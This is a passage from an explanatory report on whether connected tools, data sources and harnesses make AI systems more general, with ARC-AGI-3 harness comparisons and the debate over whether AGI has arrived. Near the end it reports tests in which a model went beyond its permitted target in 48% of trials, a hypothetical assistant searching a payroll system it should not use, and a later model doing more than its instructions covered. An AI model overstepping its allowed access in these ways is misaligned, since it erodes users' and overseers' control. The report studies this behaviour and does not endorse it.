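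The reply holds only if every system's score is off by a similar amount. Contamination helps only the models that have seen the test, and selective reporting is uneven in the same way. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulated developers who kept adjusting their entries in response to a leaderboard's feedback. On four real sets of benchmark results, some entries rose to first place and then lost it on fresh questions. Such errors matter most among the leading models, where the gaps are small. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that as a benchmark ages, most of the useful information comes from the few questions that are still hard and haven't leaked.

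Rankings are enough for a customer choosing between two systems, but a claim that a system matches a person depends on how well the system performs. If all 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* had scored 20 points lower, their ranking would have been the same.

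## Does connecting more tools and data sources make a system more general?

Connecting more data sources lets a system finish more kinds of work, and in that limited sense broadens it. But it leaves the model unchanged. If a company claims that its system is general because it draws on 300 data sources, that number is a poor guide to whether the system could handle work that nobody had prepared it for.

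### How a data source connects to a model

Suppose the wholesale firm wants its assistant to use a courier company's delivery records.

1. The courier runs a program, called a server, that offers a tool for searching the records. The harness asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns the tool's name, a description in plain English, such as "Find deliveries by customer and month", and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. The harness puts all of this into the model's input.
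3. The sales manager asks whether late deliveries came before the complaints in March. As with the mailbox and the order database, the model writes a request and the harness carries it out, this time by passing it to the courier's server. The result usually comes back as text, such as "12 deliveries, 5 late", which the harness adds to the model's input.

If the model requests an impossible date, the server can return an error that explains the mistake, and the model can correct its request.

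The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout. The model processes the delivery figures much as it would if the manager had typed them in. If the firm disconnects the courier and starts a new conversation, the model has no more information about deliveries than it did at the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness a "versatile automatic prompt engineer" because it works by controlling what the model reads. The weights change only if a developer trains the model further, perhaps on a record of which requests succeeded.

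Retrieval can be simpler, because the harness can search before the model does anything. The harness splits the firm's documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the manager's question, then adds the few passages with the closest numbers to the model's input. It can therefore match a question about a "late parcel" to a passage about a "delayed delivery". In more elaborate systems, the model controls when to search and rewrites the query if the first results are poor.

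### The Model Context Protocol

The steps in the courier example follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the message format, and *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of the security risks, describes the same steps. Anthropic released the standard in November 2024 and wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that even the best models were cut off from data because every new source needed its own custom connection.

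*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls this the "N-to-M" problem. If five AI applications each need 20 sources, developers have to write 100 separate connections. With a shared standard, they adapt each application and each source once, which makes 25 adaptations in total. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard.

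The easier it is to add a source, the less the number of sources shows about a system. Two firms could run the same model, one with five sources and the other with 500, and the difference would mostly come from how many connections their staff had switched on.

Extra sources can make a system worse. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* warns that a system with thousands of tools may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens of descriptions before it reads the user's request. Tool results use tokens too. If a model copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one program to another, the text passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* adds that loading every description at the start makes the model perform worse. Letting the model look up descriptions as it needs them reduced 150,000 tokens to 2,000 in Anthropic's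 example. Experiments have measured how much adding or removing tools changes scores.

### Four meanings of "integration"

A company that advertises an AI system "integrated with all your data" could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What the wholesaler's assistant would do | Evidence of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Access to more information | Read the courier's delivery records | Very little |
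| Access to more actions | Book a replacement delivery | Very little |
| Combining sources that overlap or conflict | Work out why two records of one parcel disagree | Some, if nobody wrote the rules for it |
| Learning to use an unfamiliar source | Work out what an undocumented database contains | The most |

Access to information or actions can matter a great deal to a user. An assistant that can't book deliveries is useless for that job, however capable its model is. A new connection could also make a system more general on Morris and colleagues' grid, which counts the tasks a system does well. But almost any competent model would gain the same tasks from the same connection and lose them without it. Under Chollet's definition, the system is no more intelligent than before, because it doesn't learn more efficiently.

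Combining sources takes more judgement. Suppose the courier's records show that a parcel arrived on 3 March, but the customer complained on 6 March that nothing had come, and the order database shows that the warehouse sent a second parcel on 7 March. A system that relies only on the courier's records will tell the manager that the customer is wrong. A better one will infer that the first parcel may have gone astray, and might check the delivery address before answering. This is evidence of general ability only if the system made the inference itself, rather than following an engineer's rule that flags any complaint dated after a delivery.

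Learning to use an unfamiliar source is the best evidence of the four. Suppose the wholesaler buys a rival whose 1990s stock database has columns named QTY_A and QTY_B, and nobody remembers what they mean. The assistant could look up a few orders whose details it already knows, notice that QTY_B is above zero only when a customer sent goods back, conclude that the column counts returns, and test this on other orders. Unlike the freight company's form reader, it would do this without a developer adapting it in advance.

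The source has to be unfamiliar, though. Models have seen many databases in training, and an MCP server describes each tool, so success with one more well-labelled database is little evidence of generality. It also matters whether the assistant retains what it learned after the conversation ends, or has to work out QTY_B again the next morning.

Burnell and colleagues count tool use as an ability in its own right. They list it under the faculty of generation, alongside controlling a body or a computer, and they list learning new "tool use frameworks" under learning. On this view, a test of general intelligence should include tools, but a system earns credit for how well it uses and learns them, not for merely having them.

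### Sources in training and sources at run time

"It learns from hundreds of sources" can also refer to training data, which differs from connected sources because training changes the model's weights. An early example is DeepMind's Gato (2022), a single network with about 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 tasks by imitating recorded examples. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 tasks.

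Gato's skills were part of the model, unlike the contents of a connected database, so it could still have played the games if its developers had cut it off from every outside source. Varied training can also make a model more general by helping it learn skills that carry over from one task to another, but it doesn't guarantee this. Although Gato learned 604 tasks, its developers generally had to train it further on demonstrations before it could do a new one.

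A connected source can't have this effect on a model that has finished training. So if a system is said to "use" 300 sources, it matters whether it trained on them or can only query them.

### From many sources to general intelligence

The company's argument has some hidden steps. Written out in full, it might run:

1. The system draws on many sources.
2. A system that draws on many sources can do many kinds of task.
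3. A system that can do many kinds of task is generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, the system is generally intelligent.

A traditional search engine, which returns a list of links, is a good test of this argument. It draws on billions of pages about law, chemistry, cookery and almost everything else, so the first premise is true. But it does essentially one task, ranking pages by how well they match a query. Someone who wants to contest a parking fine still has to read the pages, decide which rules apply and write the letter. The second premise fails because a system can cover many topics without being able to do many tasks.

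A company dashboard is a harder case because it also combines its sources. Suppose the wholesaler's dashboard merges 40 feeds of sales, stock, deliveries and staff hours. It matches customer numbers across the feeds, removes duplicates and shows profit by region each morning. Few people would call it intelligent. Engineers chose the charts and wrote the matching rules, and if the courier renames a column, a chart goes blank until somebody repairs it.

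The company's AI system may well be able to answer questions that nobody anticipated, which a dashboard can't do. But if the company connects the same 40 feeds to both, the feeds can't explain this difference. It comes from the model, which had that ability before anyone connected it to the feeds.

The third premise is doubtful as well, because a developer can add skill at many tasks one at a time. The argument becomes much stronger if the first premise is that the system can work out for itself how to use unfamiliar sources, for tasks nobody prepared it for. But then the number of sources hardly matters, because working out how to use one undocumented database would be better evidence of generality than having 300 ready-made connections.

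### The case against counting tools

Hendrycks and colleagues think tools can disguise a lack of general intelligence. They warn that capability contortions, in which a strength covers for a missing ability, can create "a brittle illusion of general capability".

Hendrycks and colleagues' first example is the context window. A model that can't store new long-term memories can still appear to remember a project if its harness puts the whole history into its input each time. They object that this is slow and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

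Their second example is retrieval, which they think hides two weaknesses. One is that models can't reliably recall what they learned in training, so they invent facts unless they can look them up. The more serious one, in their view, is that models have no memory that grows with experience.

The objection about cost is the weaker part of this case, since engineers may make long inputs cheaper, and a system can have an ability that is expensive to use. METR's latest estimates don't refute the claim about long tasks, even though they show that GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take people about a working week. AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, so the estimates don't show that a system can build on weeks of experience.

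The point about experience is more convincing. Suppose a customer mentions in January that lorries can't use the front gate. A good employee will remember this when arranging a delivery in June. An assistant that relies on retrieval will find the note only if something prompts it to search. Hendrycks and colleagues test directly whether a system applies a person's preferences over time without a reminder. A harness could search for notes before every delivery, but then an engineer has to foresee the need.

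Search can also spoil a test of memory, as in Burnell and colleagues' history example. If one system knows the date of a treaty and another looks it up, both get full marks. Psychologists usually restrict outside aids for this reason. Burnell and colleagues offer no general rule for AI and think testers will have to decide for each test whether to allow such aids.

This is a good argument for switching off search when the claim is about memory. But if the claim is that a system can answer historical questions, the test with search is the right one.

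### The case for counting tools

Burnell and colleagues nevertheless prefer to judge the whole system, including its built-in tools. They give practical reasons, such as developers' secrecy about how their products work, and point out that the brain also consists of connected parts with different functions. We don't discount the visual system when judging a person's intelligence, so it would be odd to discount a machine's built-in tools.

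The comparison fits some parts of a system better than others. A person's visual system goes wherever the person goes and develops together with the rest of the brain. A memory module that comes with every copy of a product is fairly similar. The wholesaler's order database is much less similar, since the wholesaler owns it and a different customer would have a different one. Burnell and colleagues' phrase "built-in tools" suggests roughly this boundary, though they don't define the phrase.

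*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes every result to a combination of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that gives the orders, because changing the available commands can change the outcome while the weights stay the same. That is a sensible way to report a score. But the paper also warns that a system with closer links to the outside world isn't necessarily more intelligent, and says that such a system needs stronger evidence and controls before deployment.

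People rely on tools too. An accountant would do poor work without a spreadsheet, a calculator or the tax code, and an employer would learn little by testing one that way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares AI tools with speech, writing, printing and computers, which let people move some mental work outside their heads. It argues that recent AI agents became more reliable in much the same way, through better memory stores, reusable instructions and standard connections around the model.

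Working adults all rely on tools, so it would be unfair to require a machine to do without them. But access to a tool isn't enough to make a system more general. If two people have the same spreadsheet and only one can work out why a company is losing money, the spreadsheet doesn't explain the difference.

### The extended mind

Some philosophers argue that a tool can literally be part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside it, which is usually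 called the parity principle.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the same place. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

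Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person might look up. Otto's notebook is a clear case because it has four features, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table compares three stores that the wholesaler's assistant might use on these features.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Web search | Order database | The assistant's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Usually not | Yes, for questions about orders | Depends on the harness |
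| He can get at the information easily | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| He accepts what he finds automatically | It shouldn't | Usually | Usually |
| He accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there | No | No | Yes |

Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not count as part of most people's minds. Their argument therefore gives little support to a company that counts every website its system can search. It gives more support to counting notes that a system writes for itself and routinely uses. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, would exclude such notes from their memory tests if the notes depended on an outside tool.

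*The Library Theorem* (2026), one of two recent papers that apply the idea to AI, argues that a model with an indexed store of files is a different cognitive system from the model alone. Finding one entry among a million might take a million look-ups without an index, but about 20 with a sorted one. The paper adds that a model gains nothing from the store if it answers from its training instead of consulting it.

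*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes that speed decides whether a store is eligible to count as an agent's working memory. Reading from the store must take little time compared with a step of reasoning, and the harness must routinely consult it. The paper considers a store inside the agent's own program eligible because it responds in about 0.1 milliseconds, and treats one across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, as an external tool. But both delays are tiny for a model that reasons for five seconds between look-ups, so by the same rule the slower store should sometimes qualify. Clark and Chalmers also reject the idea that a slow connection rules out a belief. They imagine a woman called Lucy whose memory has an unusually poor link to the rest of her brain, and say she still knows where the museum is.

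The main critics, Adams and Aizawa, argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that Clark confuses being connected to a mind with being part of it. Nerves make muscles contract, but a nerve isn't part of a muscle. Similarly, Otto may depend on his notebook without its being part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a property that separates thinking from other processes. One condition they propose is that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only because people agreed on it.

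They are right that dependence alone isn't enough, since Otto also depends on his shoes to reach the museum. Their proposed mark of cognition is less secure. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They also cite language processing and face recognition as evidence that brains differ from machines, but AI systems can now do both. And if the words in a notebook don't qualify, a language model's might not either, so the proposed mark might exclude the model along with its tools.

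Zed Adams and Maher take a middle position in *Cognitive Spread* (Aizawa's co-author is a different Adams, Fred). They deny that the argument for the extended mind rests on this confusion, but agree that it needs a further condition. They propose that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its states mean. An assistant that repeats a wrong delivery date from the courier's records would hardly meet that condition, but it would come closer if it noticed that the date conflicted with the customer's email and corrected its answer.

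Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, they have shown only that a notebook can be part of a mind. The notebook lets Otto do what Inga already does from memory. If he copied an encyclopedia into it, he would have more facts available, but he would not learn a card game any faster.

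## How much do scores change when tools, data sources and supporting software change?

In an ablation, researchers remove or swap one part of an AI system, leave the rest unchanged and compare the scores. If the wholesaler's assistant answers 80 of 100 questions with the courier's records connected and 55 without them, the records add 25 points on those questions. The same records would not raise the score on questions about staff holidays.

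Published comparisons vary just as widely, and many change more than one thing at a time, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference in scores.

### The same model with and without tools

In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.8% with web search and a code runner, a gain of 8.3 points. AGI Society lists a newer score of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

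Several things could explain the gain. A code runner prevents slips in a long calculation. A search engine can supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can also turn up a web page that quotes the exam question with its answer. Without a record of what the model read, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from copying answers rather than from research. ARC Prize keeps web search off in its own tests because a model's queries could leak private puzzles onto the web. Its testing policy also leaves code runners off unless a test's published settings allow them.

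GAIA, a benchmark from 2023, was an early test of assistants that use tools. Its 466 questions require tasks such as finding a particular web page or reading a spreadsheet. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) answered 15%. On the easiest of the three levels, GPT-4 answered about 9% correctly alone and 30% with plugins. On the hardest level, it answered none correctly with or without plugins. People chose the plugins for GPT-4, so the 30% score partly reflects their choices.

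The effect of tools can differ just as much between two tasks of the same kind. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 compares Claude Opus 4.6's scores with and without a harness that let it read files, search text and run commands. On a variant of one game, tr87, the harness raised its score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The average gain across the two games was about 49 points, which is far from the result on either. Only two of 14 human testers finished bp35, so the tools may have helped most where the model was already close to a solution.

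### What each ARC-AGI-3 harness keeps

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. It scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. Neither harness gave the model any information about the games.

Suppose the model is playing cd82, the paint-pouring game, and has just worked out that the aim is to copy the small picture. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, so on its next turn the model has only the notes it wrote. If those notes include "this key turns the bucket" but not "copy the picture", it has to work out the aim again.

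ARC Prize calls the other harness a Provider Adapter because it relies on features that the model's developer designed. The harness returns the model's hidden reasoning to the model at each turn, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the harness also replaces the older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

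| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The two well-known scores were measured at different effort settings. At the same setting, the model scores higher with the adapter than in the standard harness, by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 points at medium. Effort matters a great deal in the standard harness, presumably because the model has to work out the game afresh on every turn, but it hardly matters with the adapter. ARC Prize publishes only one run for each setting, so the difference between the adapter's scores of 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance.

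Games cost more when the model reasoned less per move, because it then needed more moves to finish them. The adapter saved money. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that for games Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, in a run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels it completed. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. The 62.7% score comes from a different run, so quoting it alongside the 96% without saying so would be misleading.

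### Extra help or restored memory?

The 37-point gap may exist because the adapter adds an ability that the model lacks, in which case 62.7% is the better measure of the model. Alternatively, the standard harness may remove memory that the model normally has, in which case 99.9% is the better measure.

OpenAI had argued for the second reading in July, before it released Astra. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 boards before the earliest were dropped.

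OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and its own products let them do so. When its researchers turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games, so Sol was somewhat below the average tester with these settings and far below without them.

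ARC Prize uses one plain interface for every company's model in its official scores, so that the models are easier to compare. It also argues, as The Decoder reports, that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help to solve a new task. But Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that general settings any paying developer can switch on are "fair game". He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes the comparison less equal, and asks only that testers report the settings and the cost.

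That seems the right place to draw the line, and of the two interpretations, the one about memory is better supported. The adapter contains no rules, hints or strategies for the games, and nearly everything it returns to the model originally came from the model or the game. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. A person who forgot every plan after each key press would do badly at these games, and few people would take that result as a measure of the person's reasoning.

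The usual explanation doesn't fit one result, though. Constantin points out that Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter with the reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of the benefit may instead come from a fuller record of the game, including whatever the model wrote openly as it played. The published scores aren't enough to tell, because OpenAI and ARC Prize both reported the effect of retained reasoning and compaction together.

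The standard harness measures how well a model decides what is worth writing down. This skill matters on a job that lasts for months, because no context window will hold everything. But the 62.7% score combines it with the ability to work out the rules of a game, and a reader who sees only the total can't separate the two.

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* puts OpenAI's model first, with 100% for GPT-6.2, 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The list doesn't name the harness behind each score, but it includes 99.95% for GPT-6, so it evidently uses adapter results where they exist. Comparing these scores with older ones from the standard harness makes progress look faster than it was. Constantin notes that the most widely repeated comparison,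 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed harnesses in this way.

### Custom harnesses for Claude Opus 5

The largest reported gain from a harness was with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its official score was 30.16%, from a test run only at high reasoning effort because time was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA then ran the same model inside its own agent software, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), and reported 100% on the 25 public games.

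NVIDIA built the AVO agent to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. It reads code, changes it, runs it and studies the result. A persistent memory stores earlier attempts and their results. A second component, the supervisor, checks for signs that the agent is repeating itself without making progress and suggests another approach. In one study, AVO ran continuously for seven days, tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a kernel. The best ran up to 10.5% faster than a leading rival.

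For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected this agent to the games instead of the compiler. The model received each board as text only, along with a list of the keys it could press. It finished all 183 levels in 6,624 moves.

NVIDIA's article warns against treating the 70-point difference in its subtitle, which says that the project "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%", as AVO's contribution. The two runs used different software, reasoning settings and games. The games differed because ARC Prize's official score comes from games that it keeps private. It isn't clear which set is easier. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy now calls them harder than the private games used to test commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the private one.

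Two other results give further reason to doubt that AVO's special machinery explains the result. A simpler harness called VISTA, which also uses Opus 5, completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 moves. Strands Agents, a maker of open-source agent software, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with basic file tools. If three different harnesses all bring the same model to about 100%, no feature unique to one of them can be essential. AVO used about 12% fewer moves than VISTA, but NVIDIA notes that this comparison wasn't controlled.

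NVIDIA draws the broader lesson that generality can come from "the machinery that allows reasoning and feedback to compound over time". The same agent did well at two very different jobs, which is better evidence for this than a high score on one. But two jobs are few, and engineers helped the agent move between them by supplying new tools for the games and borrowing parts of the design from VISTA, which already played them. Anyone can play the public games, so builders can also improve a harness by using their experience of the same games they test it on.

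### Notes from another model

The adapter gives a model its own notes. Agno, another company that sells agent software, instead gave several models manuals written by GPT-5.6 and had them play the public games.

| Model | Official score | Score with the manuals, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, one run | Not listed | 96.42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, another run | Not listed | 88.78% |
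| Grok 4.6 | 2.11% | 89.31% |

Grok 4.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to nearly 90% with a manual of rules that GPT-5.6 had discovered. This shows how much a connected data source can raise a score, but the higher score is almost worthless as evidence of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover the rules, and following them from a manual is a different and much easier task.

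Following a manual still takes some ability. Agno also gave the manuals to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had cleared 106 of the 183 levels when its run stopped. Scores also vary by chance, even with the manuals. Gemini's two runs differ by almost eight points, so a small difference between harnesses may be due to chance if each was run only once.

### Adding more tools

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant has five tools, and 40 of its 100 test questions concern deliveries. Connecting the courier's records could add up to 40 points. Now suppose the firm connects 200 more tools, for tasks such as payroll, advertising and parking permits, that none of the questions require. These can't raise the score. If they lead the model to pick the wrong tool on one question in 20, the score may fall by five points, and the added tool descriptions will make every question more expensive to answer. Whether the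 tasks needed the tools is therefore the most important fact to report, and a study that gives only the number of tools leaves it out.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested models with a large library of MCP tools, either loading every tool description at the start or letting the models search for tools as needed. On the company's internal tests, searching raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%.

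The systems had access to the same tools in both cases, so the number of connections can't explain the difference. Searching raised Opus 4's score by 25 points and Opus 4.5's by only 9, but Opus 4.5 already scored 79.5% without it and had less room to improve. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the newer model copes better with clutter. The reductions in failures were much closer, at 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. The newer model scored higher with either method, and both models scored higher when they had less to read.

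### Work across many applications

A system that does office work has to use several tools in the right order and carry information from one to the next. Toolathlon, a benchmark from October 2025, tests this with 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks, so access to many tools evidently didn't make it reliable.

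Scores on newer tests of this kind are higher but still uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where systems do jobs by operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business software. These totals don't show whether Astra failed a task because it chose the wrong tool, misread a result or lost track halfway through, and an engineer would need to fix each problem differently.

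Part of the progress may also come from the harness. OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, when it released Astra, and credits the two together with making tasks on another benchmark 1.9 times faster. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has improved needs to know how much each contributed, though a customer may not.

Access to more applications makes possible a kind of failure that can't happen in an exam. An assistant that can't find an order in the sales database might search the payroll system, which it shouldn't be using. A test that checks only whether the job got done would count this as a success. OpenAI tested for something similar by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and watching whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, while Astra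 never did.

A perfect score on one such test doesn't settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often can't tell what the user wanted, and tends to do more than its instructions covered. This evidence consists of one commentator's impressions and a collection of users' complaints. The same article also quotes a more favorable result. GPT-6.2 Astra passed only 37.6% of the alignment tasks in GDPx, but this was four times the previous best, partly because the model asks permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data.

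### Model or harness?

Constantin's title credits Astra's score to the harness and not the model. The scores for OpenAI's models make it possible to check.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 points |
| GPT-6 Astra (private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (private games) | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

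For these models, using a better model raised scores more than providing a better memory did. Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help Astra had when it scored 99.9%, so the harness alone probably doesn't explain Astra's result. The comparison isn't perfect, because the games differed and OpenAI's own set-up for Sol may not match ARC Prize's adapter in every detail, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. In the standard harness, where both models played the private games, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol.

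For Opus 5 the balance may well be the reverse, since a change of harness apparently took it most of the way from 30% to 100%. So no fixed share of the credit belongs to harnesses in general. A torch needs both a working battery and a working bulb. Replacing whichever one has failed can take it from darkness to full brightness, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the light comes from the battery.

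The meaning of a higher score depends on what the added part contains. The adapter contains no information about the games until the model starts to play, so any skill it reveals must already have been in the model. Agno's manuals contain the rules of the games, so a good score with them mainly shows that the model can read them. A search engine may resemble either one, depending on whether it finds a fact that the model then has to reason about or a page with the answer on it. Most custom harnesses fall between the adapter and the manuals, because they contain their builders' ideas about how to tackle a problem.

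One way to reduce the builders' share of a score is to let the model write its own harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that starts without stored memories or hand-made tools. As the model plays, it saves what it learns, writes reusable skills, assigns tasks to copies of itself and revises its own instructions. In the early and middle stages of two Pokémon games, it was about as efficient as a harness that people had designed for those games. Such a system may end up with as many tools as any other, but the model will have made most of them.

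## How strong is the evidence offered for general or superintelligent systems?

People who say that general intelligence has already arrived usually cite benchmarks along with striking conversations, famous mathematics problems and the opinions of the people who build the systems. Each of these may have a narrower explanation than general intelligence. Suppose a waiter greets customers in six languages. He may speak all six, or he may have learned only the greetings. Hearing him greet more customers won't show which is true, but asking him in one of those languages how to get to the station will, because only the first explanation predicts a useful answer.

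### Chosen examples

Microsoft researchers declared in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts. Their paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, consists mostly of examples they chose themselves. They had early access to GPT-4 and invented unusual tasks for it, partly because its training data might have included the standard benchmarks. For instance, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs in three rows of three on the book and laying the laptop flat on top of them. They also had it write code to draw a unicorn, deleted the lines for the horn and asked it to put the horn back, which it did in the right place.

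A well-chosen example can rule out some narrow explanations. For instance, a memorised drawing would not explain the repaired horn. But examples can't show how often a system succeeds. If a system completes only one in ten of 1,000 tasks, researchers still have 100 successes to publish. Bubeck and colleagues did report failures, including arithmetic errors and poor planning, and they admitted that their approach was subjective and informal, but readers couldn't calculate a success rate from the paper. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected at the time that outsiders also couldn't inspect the training data, so they couldn't check which tasks were new to the model.

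### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) made a more careful case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in Nature. Johnson writes in the University of California's account that the comment grew out of a year of discussion among the four, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and policy.

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not every skill or perfect performance, because no person meets that standard. Einstein could not speak Mandarin, and nobody is an expert in every field. They also argue that we can't look inside other people's minds, so we watch what people say and do across many subjects and conclude that general intelligence is the best explanation. Language models now hold conversations, solve hard mathematics problems and help with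 research, and Chen and colleagues argue that the same reasoning should lead us to conclude that these models have general intelligence.

This answers several bad objections, such as the claims that a system must be infallible or must think as people do. The argument is less convincing about the evidence, which includes success on the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and guesses whether the other party is human.

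In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen who wrote the comment) ran such a test with five-minute chats. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a shy young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%. If the test measured general intelligence, GPT-4o should have beaten ELIZA easily, and adding a persona should not have doubled GPT-4.5's score. Both results are consistent with a test that mostly measures how human a system's style seems.

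Chen and colleagues rely on more than the Turing test, and models can do a wide range of things. But much of that breadth could also have a narrower explanation. A system trained on nearly every subject would do well in short tests on all of them, even if it could learn nothing new that lasted beyond a conversation. GPT-5 scored zero when Hendrycks and colleagues tested that kind of lasting memory. Chen and colleagues' standard of "enough breadth" is loose enough that people can disagree about whether it includes learning, and therefore about whether this gap matters.

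### The replies in Nature

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the longer version of a reply they also published in Nature. Their main objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but few psychologists would conclude that a pigeon reasons flexibly about people.

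The pigeon example is a good reason not to read too much into one skill. It is less effective against Chen and colleagues, who appeal to many skills at once, because no pigeon has shown a comparable range.

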